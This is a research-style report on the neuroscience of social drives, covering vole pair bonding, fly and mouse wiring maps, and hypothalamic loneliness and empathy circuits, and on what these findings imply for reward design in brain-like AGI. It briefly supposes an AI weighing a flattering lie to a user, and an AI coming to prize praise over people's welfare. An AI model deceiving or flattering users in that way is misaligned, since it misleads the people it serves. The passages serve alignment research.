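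Signals from cells with opposite roles can also cancel out. If half the neurons in a block slow from ten pulses a second to five when a friend arrives, and the other half speed up from five to ten, the average stays at 7.5 and a scanner would probably detect little or nothing. The mouse's isolation and reunion neurons behave roughly like this. Nearby air-filled sinuses also distort the scanner's signal, and large arteries make the tissue move with each heartbeat.

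### Two kinds of vole

Even closely related rodents can have different social drives. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, as about 4% of mammal species do, but montane voles don't. Both species have oxytocin, but *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals* reports that its receptors are distributed differently. Prairie voles have more of them in reward areas such as the nucleus accumbens, while in montane voles they are more concentrated in areas that control sexual behaviour, including the ventromedial hypothalamus.

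*The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* reviews experiments in which blocking one vasopressin receptor before mating prevented male prairie voles from bonding. In 2004 Miranda Lim, Larry Young and colleagues added more of this receptor to one reward area in male meadow voles, which normally don't form pairs, and the males began to prefer their partners. Evolution may therefore be able to change a social drive by moving receptors, without adding a new type of cell.

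Laboratory mice also don't form stable relationships and tend to prefer unfamiliar animals, according to *Reunion with a peer partner reduces PVN oxytocin neuron immunoreactivity*. That makes them a poor choice for finding Byrnes's "friend" signal. The plan to map a prairie vole's brain alongside the mouse's therefore makes sense.

### Prairie voles without oxytocin receptors

For decades, experiments with drugs suggested that prairie voles need oxytocin receptors to form a pair bond. Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, tested this by breeding three lines of voles, each with a different mutation that disabled the receptor gene. They confirmed that the receptors were missing and housed each vole with a mate for a week. In all three lines, both sexes still preferred their partner to a stranger.

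The voles also cared for their young. Mice without the receptor can't release milk, so all their pups die soon after birth. Some of the mutant voles' pups survived to weaning, though fewer than normal, and they weighed less. The gene is therefore essential for nursing in mice but not in voles, even though both are rodents.

Berendzen and colleagues gave two possible reasons for the conflict with earlier work. The drugs may have affected other receptors, or voles that lack the receptor from conception may develop another way to bond. Some evidence supports the second explanation, because reducing the receptor in the nucleus accumbens alone disrupts pair bonding.

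Later experiments showed that the receptor still matters. Sharma, Berendzen and colleagues (2025), in *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles*, found that normal females needed six hours with a partner to show a preference for him, and normal males needed five days. Voles without the receptor showed no preference at those times, but females did after one day and males after seven. Bonded females without the receptor were also friendlier than normal to unfamiliar males.

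Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, recorded activity in the nucleus accumbens of 37 voles. Losing the receptor made females less interested in a new male and made males more interested in a new female. After bonding, neural activity in the mutant females looked much like that in normal females. The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders, fortifying their friendships* reports that females without the receptor were also slow to make friends with other females. They pressed a lever about equally often to reach a friend or a stranger.

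The oxytocin receptor seems to speed up attachment and to help bonded voles reject outsiders. Attachment can form without it, so "oxytocin causes bonding" is too crude a summary for an engineer to use. This also suggests that preferring a partner and rejecting strangers depend on partly separate mechanisms, which is useful for alignment because an engineer would want an AI to care about particular people without becoming hostile to everyone else.

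### Whether human drives differ even from those of chimpanzees

Byrnes would like wiring maps of human brains because he is seriously concerned that human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated only about six or seven million years ago, but behaviour can change faster than that. Chimpanzees and bonobos separated within roughly the last two million years, yet male chimpanzees sometimes kill members of neighbouring groups, while bonobos from different groups often mix peacefully.

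The specialists who call innate circuits conserved could still be right, because a small adjustment to an old circuit can have a large effect. Byrnes's proposed compassion circuit calculates a reward by multiplying the friend signal, arousal, and the other animal's apparent feeling. Suppose strangers have a friend value of +0.1 in one species and −0.1 in another. If a stranger is in pain (a feeling of −1) and arousal is 0.9, the reward is −0.09 for an animal of the first species and +0.09 for one of the second. The same circuit would then leave the first animal mildly distressed and the second mildly pleased.

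A difference like this wouldn't be much of a problem for an engineer, who could copy the rule and choose the friend value herself. A human drive with no counterpart in other animals would be a much bigger problem. If the wish for approval depended on cells that only people have, studying mice wouldn't explain it. Gross told Cashin-Garbutt that the brain areas behind fear and sexual desire are highly conserved, but thought people might have extra connections between these areas and the cortex.

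The best way to settle this would be to compare the groups of cells involved in social behavior, including their receptors, in people, chimpanzees and mice. In *Excerpts from my neuroscience to-do list*, Byrnes suggests starting by rerunning Tadross and colleagues' comparison on cells linked to oxytocin, parenting, aggression or loneliness. The software is open source, so somebody could do this without new animals. Researchers would then need hypothalamus tissue from chimpanzees that had died naturally, with similar numbers of cells sampled from the same places.

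Hunger neurons would provide a benchmark, because their role is known to be similar in mice and people. If the groups of social neurons matched across all three species about as well as the groups of hunger neurons, the specialists' view would look much stronger. If the hunger neurons matched but several human groups of social neurons had no counterpart in chimpanzees, Byrnes would have good reason to worry.

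Even a close match would not show what the cells compute. The US government stopped supporting invasive research on chimpanzees in 2015, so researchers would have to test this in monkeys. Marmosets are a good choice because they live in families and share infant care. A laboratory could record from the matched cells while a marmoset watched a relative in distress, then silence only those cells and see whether the animal still helped. If the cells behaved as they do in mice, engineers would have much better reason to expect the same rule in people.

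## What the fly and mouse wiring maps showed about motivation

Marblestone and Payne hope that wiring maps will help researchers find out how brains produce drives. Two existing maps offer some evidence on whether they can. FlyWire (2024) covers the whole brain of an adult fruit fly. MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks, 2025) covers about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex.

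Fly wiring maps have helped researchers discover where reward signals come from and how aggression changes what a fly attends to. A simple computer model using these maps can also predict feeding reflexes fairly well. But nobody has worked out the rule behind a drive from wiring alone, and the mouse map doesn't include the regions that matter most for motivation.

### What the two maps cost

Another team photographed the fly's brain and published the images in 2018. Software then traced the neurons, and laboratories and volunteers corrected its tracing. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) estimate that the corrections took about 33 person-years, or roughly 28 minutes per neuron.

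The mouse project began in 2016 as a $100 million effort, according to The New York Times (2025). The work took 150 scientists more than seven years, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*. In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) report that a machine cut the tissue into 27,972 slices over 12 days while people watched it in shifts. Five electron microscopes then took about six months to photograph the slices.

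| | FlyWire | MICrONS |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue | whole brain of one female fly | about 1 mm³ of one mouse's visual cortex |
| Neurons | 139,255, all proofread | about 84,000, of which 1,433 have proofread axons |
| Synapses | 54.5 million between these neurons | 524 million, detected by software |
| Activity recorded first | none | about 75,900 neurons |
| Cost | about $14 million, at the recent price of $100 per neuron | $100 million |
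| Time | 6 years from published images to finished map | about 9 years from start to publication |

The mouse map is much less complete than the fly map. Only 1.7% of the separately traced mouse neurons have a proofread axon, the long fibre that carries a neuron's output. Bae and colleagues report that an axon can need 100 to 1,000 corrections and that a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 a week. One axon can therefore take from a day to two and a half weeks.

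The fly map has gaps too. Software detected about 130 million synapses, but Dorkenwald and colleagues could link only 42% of them to an identified neuron on both sides. Most of the unlinked synapses are on thin branches of neurons, so the map is more reliable for strong connections than for weak ones.

### The fly's many reward signals

A fly uses a pair of brain structures called the mushroom bodies to learn which smells lead to food or danger. In each one, about 2,000 neurons represent smells, and their fibres pass through 15 compartments. In 2014 Yoshinori Aso, Gerald Rubin and colleagues described about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, most of which send signals to only one or two compartments. Different kinds respond to events such as sugar, water or an electric shock.

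Suppose a fly smells banana and then tastes sugar. The banana smell activates a small share of the 2,000 neurons, and the sugar makes certain dopamine neurons release dopamine in their own compartments. There, the synapses from the active smell neurons become weaker:

Δw = −η d x

Here x is the activity of a smell neuron, d is the dopamine in that compartment, and η is the learning rate. The output neurons in these compartments normally push the fly to avoid things. The smell of banana now activates them less, so the fly is more likely to approach it.

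This is good evidence that a brain can use many separate teaching signals at once, as Byrnes's theory of thought assessors requires. The match is partial because his assessors learn to predict innate signals, while these outputs mostly push the fly towards a smell or away from it. Aso and colleagues found the compartments using light microscopes and genetically labelled flies, so the discovery didn't depend on a wiring map.

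The wiring maps added information about where the dopamine neurons get their signals. In 2020 Nils Otto, Scott Waddell and colleagues used the same images as FlyWire to study one compartment with 20 dopamine neurons. They traced 821 neurons upstream of the dopamine neurons they studied and found that the 20 fell into five groups with different inputs. Only one group received direct feedback from the compartment's output neurons. Behavioural experiments suggested that this group helps the fly revise an old memory, while others help it learn about sugar.

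Researchers had been treating several signals as one. A similar study of the mouse hypothalamus could show whether a "reward" cell group contains separate groups for company, food and warmth. Otto and colleagues needed only a few hundred neurons, so they got their answer four years before FlyWire was finished.

### Courtship and aggression

The best-known courtship cells in flies, the P1 neurons, exist only in males. The first whole-brain map, FlyWire, came from a female, so it couldn't show how they connect. In 2015 Eric Hoopfer, David Anderson and colleagues found that stimulating 8–10 P1 neurons could make a male either court or fight. Weak stimulation favoured fighting, while strong stimulation made him court, then become aggressive once it stopped, sometimes for minutes. A map can show which cells P1 neurons contact, but not that the same cells produce different behaviour at different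 strengths of stimulation.

Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, have since mapped the 166,691 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which does roughly the job of a spinal cord. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* reports that sex-specific behaviours depend on a small portion of these neurons. Marblestone and Payne hope to make the same kind of comparison between mice and voles, and the fly result suggests it could greatly narrow a search.

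Individual differences make it harder to compare wiring between species. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compared the FlyWire map with an earlier map of part of another fly's brain. Strong connections, those with more than ten synapses or more than 1% of a cell's input, were highly conserved. But the number of synapses in a connection varied surprisingly, even within one animal. A researcher comparing one vole with one mouse should therefore start with the strong connections.

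Wiring maps have been more useful for understanding female aggression. In 2020 Catherine Schretter, Gerald Rubin and colleagues identified a group of neurons, aIPg, that makes females more aggressive when active and less aggressive when silenced. The researchers later used a partial map of the fly brain to find three ways an aggressive state could change vision, including a switch between two kinds of detector for moving objects. Recordings and behavioural tests confirmed that aggressive females use all three. Males use features of the same switch when they chase a female.

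This is probably the best example of a wiring map answering a question about a social drive. It is also relevant to Byrnes's account of compassion, which requires innate circuits to control what an animal attends to. But these circuits only explain how aggression affects vision, not what makes a fly aggressive or whether it finds fighting rewarding.

A third map joins a brain to its nerve cord in one animal. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, published in 2026, counts about 1,300 neurons running down from the brain and 1,800 running up to it. The 2025 preprint reports that the cells controlling muscles, hormones and organs are influenced mostly by sensors in the same part of the body. Longer circuits link these local loops, and brain regions for learning and navigation supervise them. Single neurons are often wired so that they could influence several body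 parts as well as the hormones or organs that support their movement.

Flies may have no single place where a drive turns into an action. An engineer who wants to copy only the reward system could leave out most of this circuitry, but she would first have to find where the reward system ends and the control of the body begins.

### How well wiring predicts feeding

One way to test a map is to turn it into a working model. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually returns to rest, and fires if its voltage gets high enough:

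dv/dt = (g − v)/20

dg/dt = −g/5

Here v is the voltage above rest in millivolts, g is the incoming signal, and time is in milliseconds. When an upstream neuron fires, g changes by 0.275 for each synapse between the two cells. The change is positive if the upstream neuron is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory. Software had predicted which type each neuron was from the images. The neuron fires when v reaches 7.

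One pulse through ten synapses raises v by at most 0.43, so about 16 such pulses have to arrive together to make the neuron fire. The researchers tuned only the 0.275. They chose it so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 pulses a second made a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

They then compared the model with living flies:

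- They switched on 106 types of neuron with light, one type at a time. The model had predicted that 11 would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. Of the 95 it had ruled out, four did so anyway.
- The model predicted that a group of taste neurons previously linked to attraction would discourage feeding. In real flies, activating them reduced the response to weak sugar water but didn't stop the response to strong sugar water, as the model had also predicted.
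- Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to the same grooming neuron, through 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate it, and recordings confirmed this.

The motor neuron's response to sugar depended on the wiring. Sugar activated the neuron in all 100 simulations at first, but in only one of 100 after Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the connection strengths.

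The model got 91% of 164 predictions right overall, but that figure is inflated by one test with an uneven split. Only 14 of the 106 cell types in that test made the fly extend its proboscis, so guessing "no" every time would have been right 87% of the time, compared with 95% for the model. The model got 84% of the other 58 predictions right, which is a better guide to how it would do on a new circuit, and still impressive for a model with one tuned number.

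These successes are about reflexes, though, and nothing in the model represents how hungry the fly is. Its neurons are silent until somebody activates them. Earlier experiments showed that hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons and some of the cells they contact. A modeller could imitate a hungry fly by making those neurons fire faster, but she would know to do so only because of the experiments.

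### What MICrONS found

Before slicing the mouse's brain, researchers recorded neurons in its visual cortex while it stood on a treadmill and watched films. They could later match many of the recorded cells to cells in the wiring map. They also built a digital twin of the neurons and tested it on 250 ten-second videos the mouse had never seen.

Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used these data to study how 148 neurons connected to 4,811 others. Neurons that responded to similar things were more likely to connect, both within and between visual areas. Having fibres in the same places did not fully explain this, because connected pairs were more alike than pairs whose fibres came within five thousandths of a millimetre of each other but formed no synapse. The extra similarity was mainly in what the neurons responded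 to, not in which part of the scene they covered.

The neurons a single cell connected to also resembled one another more than this rule predicts. Artificial networks trained on a simple classification task developed similar wiring patterns. Removing connections between similar units harmed performance more than removing random connections.

According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, the programme originally aimed to apply the brain's computational logic to machine learning. But artificial networks developed the wiring rule without anyone copying it from a brain, so engineers have little reason to add it by hand.

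The mouse map doesn't include the hypothalamus, so it provides no direct evidence about drives. It also doesn't show that a map of the hypothalamus would be uninformative, because the hypothalamus is organised so differently from the cortex. The map is useful for research on motivation because of its method, which is to record cells first and map them afterwards. A laboratory could record a mouse's isolation neurons while she is alone and during a reunion, then map the same tissue to see which cells connect to them.

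That would be harder than it was in the cortex. The MICrONS recordings reached about half a millimetre below the surface, while the hypothalamus is at the bottom of the brain. Researchers usually image it through an implanted lens, which damages the tissue above the hypothalamus and shows far fewer cells at once. The mouse would also need a companion, which is harder to present the same way every time than a film.

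### What wiring leaves out

A synapse count is only a rough guide to how strongly one neuron affects another, because the effect also depends on the receptors, the cell's electrical properties and recent activity. FlyWire leaves out electrical synapses because the images aren't detailed enough to show them. Shiu's model treats all neurons as silent at rest, so inhibiting one has no effect unless something else is exciting it. This probably explains why the model failed on some inhibitory cells.

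Neuropeptides are a bigger problem for research on drives. Silencing a fly neuron type called Usnea reduces feeding, but the model predicted no role for it. Shiu and colleagues blocked, in these neurons alone, a gene that cells need to process neuropeptides, and the flies behaved much as if the neurons had been silenced. The model included Usnea's wiring, but these neurons seem to act partly through neuropeptides.

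Hunger's effect on memory also depends on a neuropeptide. A hungry fly approaches a smell it has learned to associate with sugar, but a full one is much less likely to. In 2009 Michael Krashes, Scott Waddell and colleagues found that stimulating cells that release neuropeptide F made full flies act on the memory as if they were hungry. The effect depended on receptors in six dopamine neurons. A complete map of those neurons' synapses would not show that they respond to hunger.

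The most systematic test was in the worm. Randi, Leifer and colleagues measured how signals travel between its neurons and compared the results with its wiring. When they repeated the experiment in mutant worms that couldn't release neuropeptides normally, some signals disappeared. Many of these had travelled between neurons with no direct connection, and some took less than a second. The measured signals also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than models based on its anatomy.

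Internal states can change behaviour without any change in the wiring. A feeding worm switches between wandering widely and staying in one spot, often for minutes at a time, while its connectome stays the same. In 2013 Steven Flavell, Cornelia Bargmann and colleagues showed that serotonin prolongs staying, while a neuropeptide called PDF prolongs wandering.

Wiring predicted much more in the fly than in the worm, but the tests were very different. Shiu and colleagues mostly tested whether a strong, fast input would reach a known output, while the worm researchers measured signals between thousands of pairs of neurons, regardless of what those neurons do. Drives are slow, depend on the animal's state and often involve neuropeptides, so the worm results are probably the better guide to how well a model based only on wiring would work in the hypothalamus.

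Researchers can recover some of the chemical signals that wiring maps miss. In 2023 Lidia Ripoll-Sánchez, William Schafer and colleagues drafted a map of neuropeptide signals in the worm C. elegans. They combined data on which genes each neuron uses with laboratory tests of which peptides activate which receptors. A similar map of the mouse hypothalamus would show, for example, which cells could respond to oxytocin, but not when oxytocin reaches them or how much arrives. Laboratories would still have to measure that in living animals.

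### What AI could add

In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to help researchers interpret wiring maps as well as trace neurons. They note that the first worm map took about ten years and a later team finished eight in two, but explanations of the worm's behaviour have not improved as quickly. They think evolution has made brains too complicated for people to reduce to simple explanations by hand.

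They propose judging whether researchers understand a circuit by whether a model can

- simulate its activity
- predict what happens when somebody silences cells or cuts connections
- generate artificial wiring diagrams that look like real ones

The second test is the most useful for drives. For example, a model of the loneliness circuit should predict that silencing the reunion neurons doesn't make a reunited mouse seek more contact. Few people would guess this from a diagram in which those neurons signal that the mouse has had enough contact. A model that predicted it without being given the result would deserve some trust.

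Jain and Lichtman also expect AI to infer missing values, such as the strength of each synapse, by combining a map with recordings from the same tissue. But several sets of values can fit the same recording. For example, a cell's net input is 2 whether it receives excitation of strength 5 and inhibition of strength 3, or excitation of 9 and inhibition of 7. Silencing the inhibition would distinguish the two cases, because the net input would rise to 5 in the first and 9 in the second. Better AI therefore won't remove the need for experiments on living animals, though it could help researchers choose which experiments to do.

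Jain leads Google's work on wiring maps, so he has reason to be optimistic. The essay proposes goals but gives no dates for reaching them. AI can already predict the activity of visual neurons, but nobody has yet shown that it can predict the activity of the neurons underlying a drive.

If Jain and Lichtman are right that brains rarely have simple explanations, an AI model might predict everything a mouse's hypothalamus does without giving engineers a rule they could understand. An engineer who used such a model as a reward function would copy the urge to attack along with the urge to care. She would do better to run thousands of simulated experiments on the model, changing one input at a time, and look for a simple rule to test in living mice.

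## Candidate questions compared

A laboratory looking for a simple rule in the hypothalamus needs a precise question. This section compares six questions about social drives with two broader projects, a whole-mouse wiring map and a human emulation. Each of the six questions is narrow enough for a short series of experiments to address, though not all of them by 2036.

Byrnes sorted the open problems in *Excerpts from my neuroscience to-do list* by difficulty:

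- Relatively straightforward: clear up the anatomy of innate reactions to smell, solve two small mathematical problems about heritability, and review the research on hypothalamic cell groups for social behaviour.
- Hard: explain how imprinting, nest building and pack hunting become attached to the right situations, extend his theory to anger and venting, explain more of the personality disorders, and search large brain datasets for anything useful.
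- Extremely hard: work out which simulated tests would help make brain-like AGI safe, and reconcile his theory with research on personality.

He didn't expect anything to come of the list, but by July 2026 readers seem to have solved both of its mathematical problems. Most of the other items require reading and theory, and answering them would rarely show an engineer what to build. In Foresight Institute's *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*, he asks what reward function would produce a desire for revenge or a sense of fairness. Those questions are closer to alignment, but they are too broad for one experiment.

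### Do learned predictors feed specific cells in the hypothalamus?

Byrnes's theory requires thought assessors, each of which learns to predict one innate signal and connects to the cells that produce that signal. If he is right, silencing one assessor should remove a learned reaction but leave the innate one intact.

The closest evidence is about hunger. *A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance* (Walker, Lowenstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that hunger neurons in mice became more active within an hour when food was removed at the start of the night, when mice normally eat. This happened before the hormones that signal energy stores had changed, whereas researchers used to think the neurons became active gradually as the body ran short of energy. The researchers traced the response to another group of cells in the hypothalamus, which excites the hunger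 neurons. When a hungry mouse got food, these cells went quiet before the mouse touched it. Silencing them for a long period made mice eat less.

Some of these predictions are learned. The review *Hedonics Act in Unison with the Homeostatic System* reports that a learned food cue can make rats eat, and that this depends on connections from the amygdala and prefrontal cortex to the lateral hypothalamus. The theory predicts connections like these. But *Lateral hypothalamus and eating* suggests that the lateral hypothalamus helps with the learning, whereas Byrnes expects it mainly to receive predictions from elsewhere.

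A laboratory could test the theory on a social drive with the mouse's loneliness cells:

1. Play a tone to an isolated mouse each time her sister is about to join her, until the tone alone quietens the isolation neurons.
2. Silence the cells in the amygdala or lateral septum that connect to the isolation neurons. The tone should stop working, but her sister's touch should still quieten them.
3. Play a new tone and then switch on the reunion neurons with light. If the predictor learns from this innate signal, the new tone should also come to quieten the isolation neurons, without affecting hunger neurons.

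The cells and tools already exist, so this would probably take four to six years. Some follow-up questions about known circuits have taken one to three years, but others have taken much longer. In 2014, Michael Krashes, Bradford Lowell and colleagues found that cells in this part of the hypothalamus excite hunger neurons. Lowell's laboratory needed another 11 years to show what those cells signal, partly because it had no gene that marked only those cells.

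If the theory passes the test, an engineer has a reason to build separate predictors and check each one. Suppose an AI is considering a flattering lie and predicts +0.8 for the user's pleasure and −0.6 for the harm that follows. A single predictor of total reward would output only +0.2, the same as for a harmless joke. If the brain has no separate predictors, Byrnes's compassion circuit lacks the input it needs, and the engineer should look for another design.

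### Why don't animals unlearn empathy?

A pain predictor that never stopped learning, like the one in the example of Anna and Ben, could quickly lose its response to others. If its output starts at 1 and each false alarm reduces it by 10%, the output after 20 false alarms is 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. Empathy can last only if something prevents this decline.

There are at least four explanations, and each would lead an engineer to a different design.

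| Explanation | What an experiment should find | What an AI designer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Learning stops while the animal attends to another (Byrnes) | the response lasts, but fades if researchers force learning to continue | freeze the predictor at those moments |
| The brain represents both kinds of pain too similarly to separate them (Millidge) | the response lasts even when learning continues | add no special mechanism, but check that empathy survives as the AI gets better at telling the cases apart |
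| Companions' welfare predicts the animal's own | the response fades once a companion's fate no longer affects the animal | avoid relying on empathy in an AI that doesn't need people |
| The response lasts, but the animal learns to look away | the response returns when the animal can't look away | control what the AI pays attention to |

The third explanation comes from a commenter on *Against empathy-by-default*, who argued that being nice to people pays off in almost every environment. Byrnes replied that people drop habits when their circumstances change. He learned as a child that he was forbidden to drive, but started driving without hesitation once he was old enough. He added that teenagers often care little about their parents' welfare even while still depending on them.

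An experimenter could mistake an animal's looking away for a fading empathic response. A comment on Millidge's *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* points out that someone who saw people punched every day might stop cringing, either because the reaction had faded or because they had learned to direct their attention elsewhere. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to track where the animal looks and sometimes make the other animal's distress impossible to ignore.

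Rats are a good place to start. In 2019 Maria Carrillo, Christian Keysers, Valeria Gazzola and colleagues found neurons in the rat's anterior cingulate cortex that responded both to the rat's own pain and to the sight of another rat receiving a shock. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* suggests this region as one possible location for the predictor. In 2020 Julen Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues let rats choose between two levers that delivered food, one of which also shocked a neighbour. Many rats used the harmful lever less, even when it delivered twice as much food, but not when it delivered three times as much. Rats that had felt shocks themselves avoided it more, as one would expect if Byrnes's theory were right.

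A laboratory could run the lever test for weeks and record these neurons to see whether the response fades. It could then try to force learning to continue while a rat watches its neighbour. Byrnes suggests that the brain might stop the learning by cancelling the error signal, changing a chemical such as acetylcholine, or weakening the cortical pattern that the predictor learns from. If researchers manipulated the wrong mechanism, the response would last and Millidge would appear to be right. They should first show that the same manipulation makes a rat learn faster from its own shocks.

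The experiment could also test Byrnes's claim, in *Social drives 1*, that the brain's reward function contains learned predictors. For example, an innate spider detector can't see a spider hidden under the bed. If only the detector could cause displeasure, people would soon learn to stop the displeasure by closing their eyes. They keep avoiding hidden spiders because the prediction "there's a spider nearby" is itself unpleasant. If empathy works the same way, seeing a neighbour in pain should keep producing a punishment signal in the rat's brain. An engineer would then put the predictor inside the AI's reward function, so that thinking about somebody's suffering was enough to produce a negative reward.

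Heyes argues for a rival view in *Empathy Is Not in Our Genes*, that people learn the mechanism that lets them catch one another's feelings. An engineer who accepted this would pay more attention to an AI's early training. Researchers could test a version of this view by raising rats that never see another animal in distress while they are distressed themselves.

The whole programme would probably take five to eight years. It needs about three successive follow-up studies to locate the predictor, show that it keeps responding and force it to learn.

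### Is the wish for approval a separate innate signal?

Byrnes used to think the brain had a dedicated drive to win admiration. He now thinks the compassion circuit produces the desire for admiration. A third possibility is that children learn to value approval because it so often comes with food, help and affection. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, similarly questions whether people inherit special mechanisms for following rules, and proposes a cultural explanation. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval acts as a reward, which fits all three possibilities.

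Byrnes suggests that even if one circuit produces both compassion and the wish for approval, some people could have much more of one than the other because the circuit fires in different situations for different people. He imagines Phoebe, who barely reacts to a person across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact. Her circuit fires mostly when people are thinking about her, so she learns to want their approval more than their happiness. He predicts that thrill-seekers and others with low arousal will care more about status relative to compassion, but he hasn't tested this. A psychologist could do so within a year or two, although a positive result wouldn't rule out learning as the explanation.

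People's descriptions of themselves can't settle it either. A reader of *Social drives 2* reported feeling almost no concern for others, but caring intensely about what they thought. Byrnes suggested that the reader felt concern without noticing it, or had found it so painful that they learned to avoid it. The reader accepted part of this and rejected part.

An experiment with dogs would be better. In 2016, Peter Cook, Gregory Berns and colleagues scanned 15 dogs and found that, in most of them, a reward area of the brain responded at least as strongly to a signal for their owner's praise as to one for food. But these dogs had spent years learning that praise often comes with treats and play. Researchers could raise puppies with machines that supply their food and toys, so that praise never predicts either, and then test whether the puppies will work for praise.

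That study would take about three years and could show whether dogs find praise rewarding without this learning, but not whether praise and compassion share a circuit. To test that, researchers would have to find the compassion cells in an animal that seeks approval, perhaps a marmoset, silence them, and see whether the animal also stops seeking approval. They haven't yet found the cells or developed a good behavioural test, so an answer before 2040 seems unlikely.

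The answer would matter a great deal to an AI designer. If approval has its own innate signal, she can leave that signal out. If the brain learns to value approval from other rewards, an AI could learn to value it too whenever pleasing people earns reward, and she would have to break the link between the two. If approval and compassion share a circuit, she could make the circuit fire mainly when people aren't paying attention to the AI, so that the AI learns to care more about their welfare than their praise. She might also want to copy some of the drive for approval, but in the comments on *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien*, Byrnes says he isn't claiming that doing so would solve alignment.

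### How does the brain compute and satisfy the need for company?

Activity in a mouse's isolation neurons falls long before a reunion has satisfied her need for contact, so something must track how much more she needs. Liu and colleagues found that after a brief reunion, the activity of the isolation and reunion neurons returned to its pre-reunion pattern over several minutes, and faster in mice with a stronger need for company. Silencing the isolation neurons before a reunion also reduced the contact a mouse sought. Their activity may build up a slower signal in other cells, as the activity of hunger neurons seems to.

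Researchers could find the equation by isolating mice for between an hour and five days, interrupting their reunions after 1, 5 or 20 minutes, and measuring how much contact they still want. They would fit several equations to data from half the mice and use them to predict the behaviour of the other half.

Predicting behaviour across mouse strains would be a harder test. Liu and colleagues compared six strains and found that isolation affected BALB/c mice weakly, C57 mice moderately and FVB mice strongly. The isolation neurons were also more active in FVB than in C57 mice. A good equation should predict a new strain's behaviour after researchers change only one or two constants. It would also have to account for the number of companions, because isolated mice preferred a chamber with three mice to one with a single mouse.

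Researchers already have the cells and the behavioural test, so they could begin immediately and would probably need two to four years. Publication can add to that, as it did for Liu and colleagues, whose journal article appeared 21 months after they posted their first version in May 2023.

The answer might help an engineer decide how to represent loneliness in an AI's reward function. But few people trying to build a safe AI need it to feel lonely, and an engineer who did could compare the options in a simulation without waiting for results from mice.

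### Which social cell groups differ between mice and humans?

An analyst could use existing data to begin the comparison that Byrnes suggests. The loneliness cells would be a good first test because Liu and colleagues identified marker genes for them: *Mc4r* and *Cartpt* in isolation neurons, and *Trhr* in most reunion neurons. The analyst would look for groups of human cells in which the same genes are active, using the hunger neurons as a benchmark.

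The role of *Mc4r* could also be tested in people using existing data. About three people in a thousand carry a variant that disables one copy of the gene, and many of them have obesity. The UK Biobank, a health study of half a million volunteers, has genetic data and answers to a question about loneliness, so an analyst could check whether carriers are less lonely than non-carriers of similar weight. A null result wouldn't mean much, since a gene can mark a cell without being essential to the cell's function.

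Either analysis should take 6 to 12 months because the data and methods already exist. An engineer could use the results to decide which mouse findings to trust, though not what reward to write. If the isolation neurons had a close human match and the comforting neurons didn't, she would trust a rule derived from the comforting neurons less, and a funder would move research on those neurons to monkeys.

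### Which circuits differ between a pair-bonding and a promiscuous vole?

Researchers would first group the cells in the hypothalamus and reward areas of prairie voles and meadow voles, close relatives with different mating habits. They would then record from the groups that differ between the species while the animals meet partners and strangers. Finally, they would alter these differences one at a time to see which changes make a meadow vole bond or stop a prairie vole from bonding.

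Scientists have already done this for single receptors. Thomas Insel and Lawrence Shapiro reported the difference in voles' oxytocin receptors in 1992, 12 years before the experiment that added a vasopressin receptor to meadow voles. With modern methods, researchers could compare the cells in two or three years, but working out which differences matter would probably take eight to ten.

A wiring map would help, but the prairie vole is the only vole in Marblestone and Payne's plan. Comparing its brain with a laboratory mouse's would reveal many differences unrelated to bonding. At their average cost of $30 million per brain, adding a meadow vole would raise the $150 million budget by a fifth.

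If a receptor explains the difference, an engineer would change the strength of one connection in the AI's reward function, and if a new type of cell explains it, she would add a new input. Neither answer would affect her design very much, because she can already choose how strongly an AI should favour particular people.

### Ratings

The table below also includes the two broad projects. A whole-mouse wiring map could show researchers which cells to test to answer the questions about predictors and empathy. A human emulation would let developers skip writing a reward function.

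The high, medium and low ratings below and the dates for the six narrow questions are new judgements made for this comparison. The dates are based on work starting in January 2027. A high rating is good for answerability and effect on design, but bad in the other two columns.

| Question or project | Likely answer | Answerable by 2036 | Dependence on brain-like AGI | Effect on design | Risk of speeding up capabilities |
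|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned predictors | 2031–2032 | high | high | medium | medium |
| Why empathy lasts | 2032–2034 | medium | medium | high | low |
| Wish for approval | after 2040 | low | high | high | low |
| Need for company | 2029–2030 | high | high | low | low |
| Mouse and human cell groups | 2027 | high | high | medium | low |
| Two vole species | 2035–2037 | medium | high | low | low |
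| Whole-mouse wiring map | 2028–2033 | medium | high | medium | medium |
| Human emulation | late 2040s or later | low | low | high | high |

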